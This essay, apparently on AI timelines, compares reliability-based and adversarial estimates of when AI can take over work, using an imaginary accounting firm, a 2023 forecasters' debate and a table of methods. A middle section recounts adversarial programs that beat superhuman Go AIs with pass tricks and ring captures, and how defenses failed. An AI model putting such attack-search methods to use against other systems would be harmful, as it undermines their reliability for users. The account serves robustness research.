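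The 2029 figure is also slightly out of date because it includes the 10% probability assigned to years that have passed without transformative AI. Removing that 10% and scaling up the rest moves the median to about 2030. Epoch AI says the model's output isn't its authors' overall view of when transformative AI will arrive.

The newer AI Futures Model also uses a required level of effective compute, but derives it from measures such as time horizons. People have estimated those measures for current models, but nobody appears to have estimated the slowdown factor for them.

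## What each kind of estimate implies

Putting one imaginary model through both a reliability-based estimate and an adversarial one shows how far apart the two dates can be.

### One model, two dates

Suppose that in January 2027 the accounting firm has an AI that gets 8% of payment batches wrong, and its failure rate halves every six months. Nobody can check the payments in time and a wrong batch costs $10,000, so the AI breaks even at a success rate of about 98%. Cutting the failure rate from 8% to 2% takes two halvings, or one year, so the reliability-based date is January 2028.

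One of the partners asks instead when the AI's mistakes will be hard to find. She hires a searcher who is 20 times better than chance at picking batches the AI gets wrong and who needs four minutes per try. She will call failures hard to find once he needs 40 hours on average, or 600 tries. By the search-cost formula, the failure rate must then be:

f = 1 / (20 × 600) = 1 / 12,000

Getting from 1 in 50 to 1 in 12,000 takes 7.9 more halvings, or almost four years. The adversarial date is the end of 2031. The gap between the two dates is:

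gap = h × log2(f1 × m × n)

Here h is the halving time, f1 is the failure rate at break-even, m is the searcher's advantage over chance and n is the number of tries he must need. The table shows the gap in years when f1 is 2% and n is 600.

| Failures halve every | No advantage | 20 times better than chance | 100 times better | 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
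| 6 months | 1.8 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 1 year | 3.6 | 7.9 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| 2 years | 7.2 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 27.1 |

The gap depends heavily on how quickly failures halve, and the evidence on that is poor. When success is already common, failures halve about every 1.7 years on the MIT study's curve but every 2.6 months at the pace of the Remote Labor Index. With a searcher 20 times better than chance, the gap is more than 13 years at the MIT study's rate and less than two years at the Remote Labor Index's.

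The halving time may also change. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. If the same were true of failure rates, a four-year gap would shrink to two. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

The weakest assumption is probably that the searcher's advantage stays at 20. While the AI fails on 2% of batches, a searcher can do at most 50 times better than chance, because every try then finds a failure. Once failures are rare, a searcher who knows what causes them could do thousands of times better than chance. If that advantage doubles every year from 2028, the gap grows from four years to eight, and if it doubles every six months, the AI never reaches the adversarial date.

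The 40-hour bar is arbitrary, but it matters less because raising it to 80 hours delays the forecast date by only six months. For work that tolerates only one failure in 100,000, the reliability-based date would come a year and a half after the adversarial one, rather than before it.

### Adoption in stages

A reliability-based date applies to one kind of work, so a forecast for a whole firm is a series of dates. This is the series for the imaginary AI, if it fails equally often at reports and payments:

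| Step | Success rate needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes reports that a partner checks | 25% | mid-2025 |
| AI makes payments, with a check that catches nine mistakes in ten | 85% | mid-2026 |
| AI makes payments that nobody can check in time | 98% | early 2028 |
| The firm stops checking payments | 99.8% | mid-2029 |
| A skilled searcher needs 40 hours to find a failure | 99.99% | end of 2031 |

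The order depends on how much a mistake costs the firm after any checking. Most of the savings come early, while failures are still easy to find. The searcher needs ten minutes to find a mistake when the firm hands over the payments it can't check, and an hour and a half when it stops checking the others. A critic could therefore find new examples of AI failures every day even while AI was taking over much of the firm's work.

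Regulation may also divide adoption into stages. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* expects AI to start in jobs that need no government approval, and success there to provide evidence for allowing it elsewhere. The post also gives even odds that AI will take less than four years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to being obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. It expects adoption to take longer than that, so the later stages may involve far better AI than the early ones.

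Adoption in stages can also stall. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow scenario in which people hand AI the self-contained parts of their work and keep the rest. The work they keep limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. If AI does half of a researcher's work instantly, the researcher works at most twice as fast. By 2035 in this scenario, AI is in everyday use and the economy has changed, but not drastically.

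### What an adversarial date adds

An adversarial search can include tasks that nobody listed. For example, a searcher might try a tax return with a second deadline hidden in the client's letter, a case that may not appear in the firm's records. By a late adversarial date, people have searched widely and found few tasks that AI fails at, which is better evidence that AI can handle unfamiliar work than a high score on a fixed sample.

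It is also more informative about hostile users, although the bar should then depend on how much a failure is worth to them. If a wrong batch gets a thief $10,000, then 40 hours of searching earns him $250 an hour. If he could earn $50 an hour elsewhere, the search is worth his time until it takes 200 hours, a bar the AI reaches 14 months after the original one. If he can repeat the trick 100 times before anyone notices, the bar rises to 20,000 hours, which moves the original date from the end of 2031 to mid-2036.

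Hostile users can also delay ordinary adoption. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* lists, as one sign of fast progress, AI agents that resist trickery and scams well enough for people to use them widely. A firm that takes instructions from strangers by email needs that resistance much sooner than one whose AI sees only internal files.

For work in which a single error is ruinous, the main advantage of an adversarial date is that it is based on a low failure rate. If the firm makes one batch of payments each working day, a failure rate of 2% means five failures a year, while a rate of 1 in 12,000 means one about every 48 years.

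A directed search is also a faster way to gain confidence in a rate that low. By the rule of three, the firm would need 36,000 random tries without a failure, or 2,400 hours of work. The searcher who is 20 times better than chance would need 1,800 tries, or 120 hours. This works only if he is in fact 20 times better, which is hard to know when he finds nothing.

### Go programs that lose to odd play

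An AI can be highly capable even if an adversarial search finds ways to make it fail. The clearest example comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, plays much better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program just to beat it. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it couldn't see the network's internal values.

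The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, then passed as well and won on points. Training the attacker took about 20 days on a single graphics chip, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, but the trick worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all.

The researchers then blocked early passes and trained a second attacker. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring because KataGo fails to detect the danger. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Blocking the first trick had raised the computing power needed to find a failure by as much as a hundredfold, though the second attacker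 also beat a much stronger opponent.

The attacker is a poor player that loses to amateurs, but human experts can copy its strategy without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs. KataGo would still be a strong practice partner for a Go club, but a website that offered $1,000 to anyone who could beat it would quickly lose a lot of money.

These results also show how large a searcher's advantage can be. Suppose KataGo loses one game in 10,000 to strong opponents who play normally. An attacker that wins 97% of the time then has an advantage of 9,700, which would make the gap in the accounting example more than eight years instead of four.

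*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three later defenses, which had limited success. In one, KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the new versions defended well against the original attacker. But a new attacker using a different method won 91% of games after training with 6% as much computing power as KataGo.

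For the second defense, the researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning. A newly trained attacker then beat the final defender 81% of the time at a moderate search setting, using less than 5% of the defender's training compute. Finally, they built a program with a different type of neural network, and it lost 78% of games to a ring attack.

The defenses did make failures harder to find. When the final defender from the nine rounds searched eight times as many positions per move, the new attacker won only 4% of games, although another attacker that used more computing power still won 42% when the defender searched even more positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that blocking any single known attack took little computing power. Finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them. A company that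 fixes each reported failure may therefore end up with an AI that still fails the next time someone searches for new attacks.

*Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes another example besides Go, AI agents for a two-player fighting game. A program trained to exploit these agents learned to beat every one of them more than half the time, and people could defeat them fairly consistently by staying defensive and timing low kicks. These are specialized game programs that learned mainly by playing, so we can't infer from the results how often language models have such weaknesses. But the results do show that superhuman average performance doesn't always remove them.

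### People fail searches too

If an adversarial estimate requires AI to withstand a search for failures that no person would withstand, it no longer estimates when AI will be able to do what people can. Competent people also make bad decisions in some situations, and con artists make a living by finding those situations.

Tseng and colleagues deal with this by calling a Go program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human wouldn't. None of the defended programs met this standard.

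The partner at the accounting firm could first have the searcher look for mistakes by human accountants. Suppose the accountants get 1% of batches wrong, and the searcher is five times better than chance at choosing batches that confuse them. He will find a mistake in 20 tries on average, which takes 80 minutes. For its mistakes to be as hard to find as the accountants', the AI needs a failure rate of 1 in 400, which it reaches in July 2029. Using this human baseline instead of the 40-hour bar makes the adversarial date about two and a half years earlier.

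The comparison also has to give the human and the AI the same chance to learn from earlier tries. A person who falls for a trick once will look out for it next time, but the Go programs did not learn while the attackers practiced on them. The partner could either let the AI learn between tries, which is closer to ordinary work, or use a new accountant for each try, which is closer to how companies currently deploy many AI models.

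### High scores that hide untested work

Reliability-based estimates can be too early if the test leaves out part of the job. Suppose an AI gets 98% of the tasks in a test right, but the test covers only 60% of the job. If the AI gets 70% of the remaining tasks right, its overall success rate is about 87%. If its failure rate halves every six months, it will take about another 16 months to reach 98% on the whole job.

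Critics of METR's time horizon think something like this is happening. Witkin notes that few of METR's tasks require using a limited resource efficiently. Lee points out that workers often have to decide what needs doing, that their goals can change during a project, and that they may disagree about whether the result is good. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that AI does much worse on this kind of work.

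In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that a model with a 16-hour time horizon on software tasks could watch a new two-hour film and sensibly discuss the plot.

A directed search could expose such gaps quickly, since the searcher would try the other 40% of the job. But it wouldn't show how often those tasks come up. An employer considering handing a job to AI could use a search to find what the sample lacks, then estimate the success rate on a larger sample.

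### Three forecasters in 2023

The choice of evidence matters just as much when experts forecast by judgment. In *AI Timelines*, a written conversation from 2023, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to find out why they disagreed about when AI would be able to replace people in 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of four years. Cotra, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40.

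Kokotajlo relied on models of how much computing power AI would need and on his expectation that AI would speed up AI research. He thought AI could still make mistakes, as long as it could notice and recover from them. He also thought most of the necessary training could be on short tasks, with a small amount on long ones.

Cotra started from similar models but gave more weight to AI's weaknesses. AI was bad at learning new skills from a few examples and often failed on strange or hostile inputs. She compared this to self-driving cars, whose vision had seemed good enough years earlier except in rare situations. Useful products had also arrived more slowly than she had expected. She didn't think any of these problems ruled out a four-year timeline, but each made it less likely. She gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace these workers within three to four years.

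Erdil gave only a 50% chance that a model based on computing power captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of it, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra. If the model was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. He thought the AI of the early 2030s would be very good at some things but have "bizarre failure modes," like GPT-4's trouble with tic-tac-toe.

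Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how to allow for unexpected delays. Kokotajlo would add about three years to a forecast, while Erdil would multiply the forecast time. Kokotajlo argued that plans with many steps usually run late, but that this is no reason to flatten a measured trend.

Kokotajlo then sketched a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2026, and each of them estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 if events reached a given stage:

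| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a general-purpose AI agent becomes popular | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Late 2025: millions treat AI as a coworker, and it roughly doubles researchers' productivity at AI companies | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does almost all the research at the company that built it | 95% | 87% | 95% |

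Erdil's estimate barely changes as AI products improve, then jumps at the last stage, because he took that stage to mean that AI was running almost the whole company. If AI automated only the research, his estimate would be far below 95%. He also said his forecast would move closer to Cotra's if AI could learn an unfamiliar type of video game in about an hour. AI's success on ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to meeting that test, although the games in ARC-AGI-3 are small puzzles.

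About a year later, a reviewer wrote that the disagreements still mattered but that progress was well ahead of Erdil's expectations. Erdil had imagined an AI company taking ten years to reach around $30 billion in annual earnings, and the trend now pointed to about three years. The reviewer thought Kokotajlo's scenario had been somewhat too fast for 2024. Kokotajlo kept his median of 2027 and explained that the scenario had never been his median forecast.

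Cotra shortened her estimate substantially, mainly because AI was improving almost twice as fast as she had expected at tasks that take a few hours. But she had again overestimated how useful it would be to non-programmers. Erdil reduced his median to 30 years, and then to about 20 in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025).

The evidence so far on the speed of progress favors the two shorter forecasts. It doesn't show whether odd failures will delay the replacement of whole jobs, which was an important part of Erdil's case, and even the date Kokotajlo gave in 2023 is still a year away.

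### The methods compared

The dates in this table refer to different events, so their average would have no clear meaning.

| Method | What it dates | Latest date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates in the MIT study | Near-perfect results on text-based tasks | About 2035 | The newest models in the data are from August 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index trend | 90% and 99% success on freelance projects | August 2027 and May 2028 | Most of the recent rise comes from one model |
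| METR's time horizon | 50% success on tasks that take a person a working year | Mid-2028 to end of 2029 | Half the attempts fail, and the tasks are tidier than real work |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | Lifland and colleagues don't know how much AI speeds up programmers today |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Outsiders can't check the key evidence |
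| Survey of AI researchers | AI better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | A nearly identical question about occupations gives 2098 |
| Judgment of one forecaster | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 | Erdil gave this estimate in April 2025, before much of the recent progress |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | November 2030 | One successful demonstration is enough, and it includes building a model car |
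| Direct Approach | Transformative AI | 2029, or about 2030 without the years already past | It rests on a guess about how slowly people recognize AI writing |
| Chollet's criterion | No task left that is easy for people and hard for AI | Early 2030s | The date depends on how fast people write new tests |
| Search effort | Failures too costly to find | None | Nobody appears to have measured it for current models |
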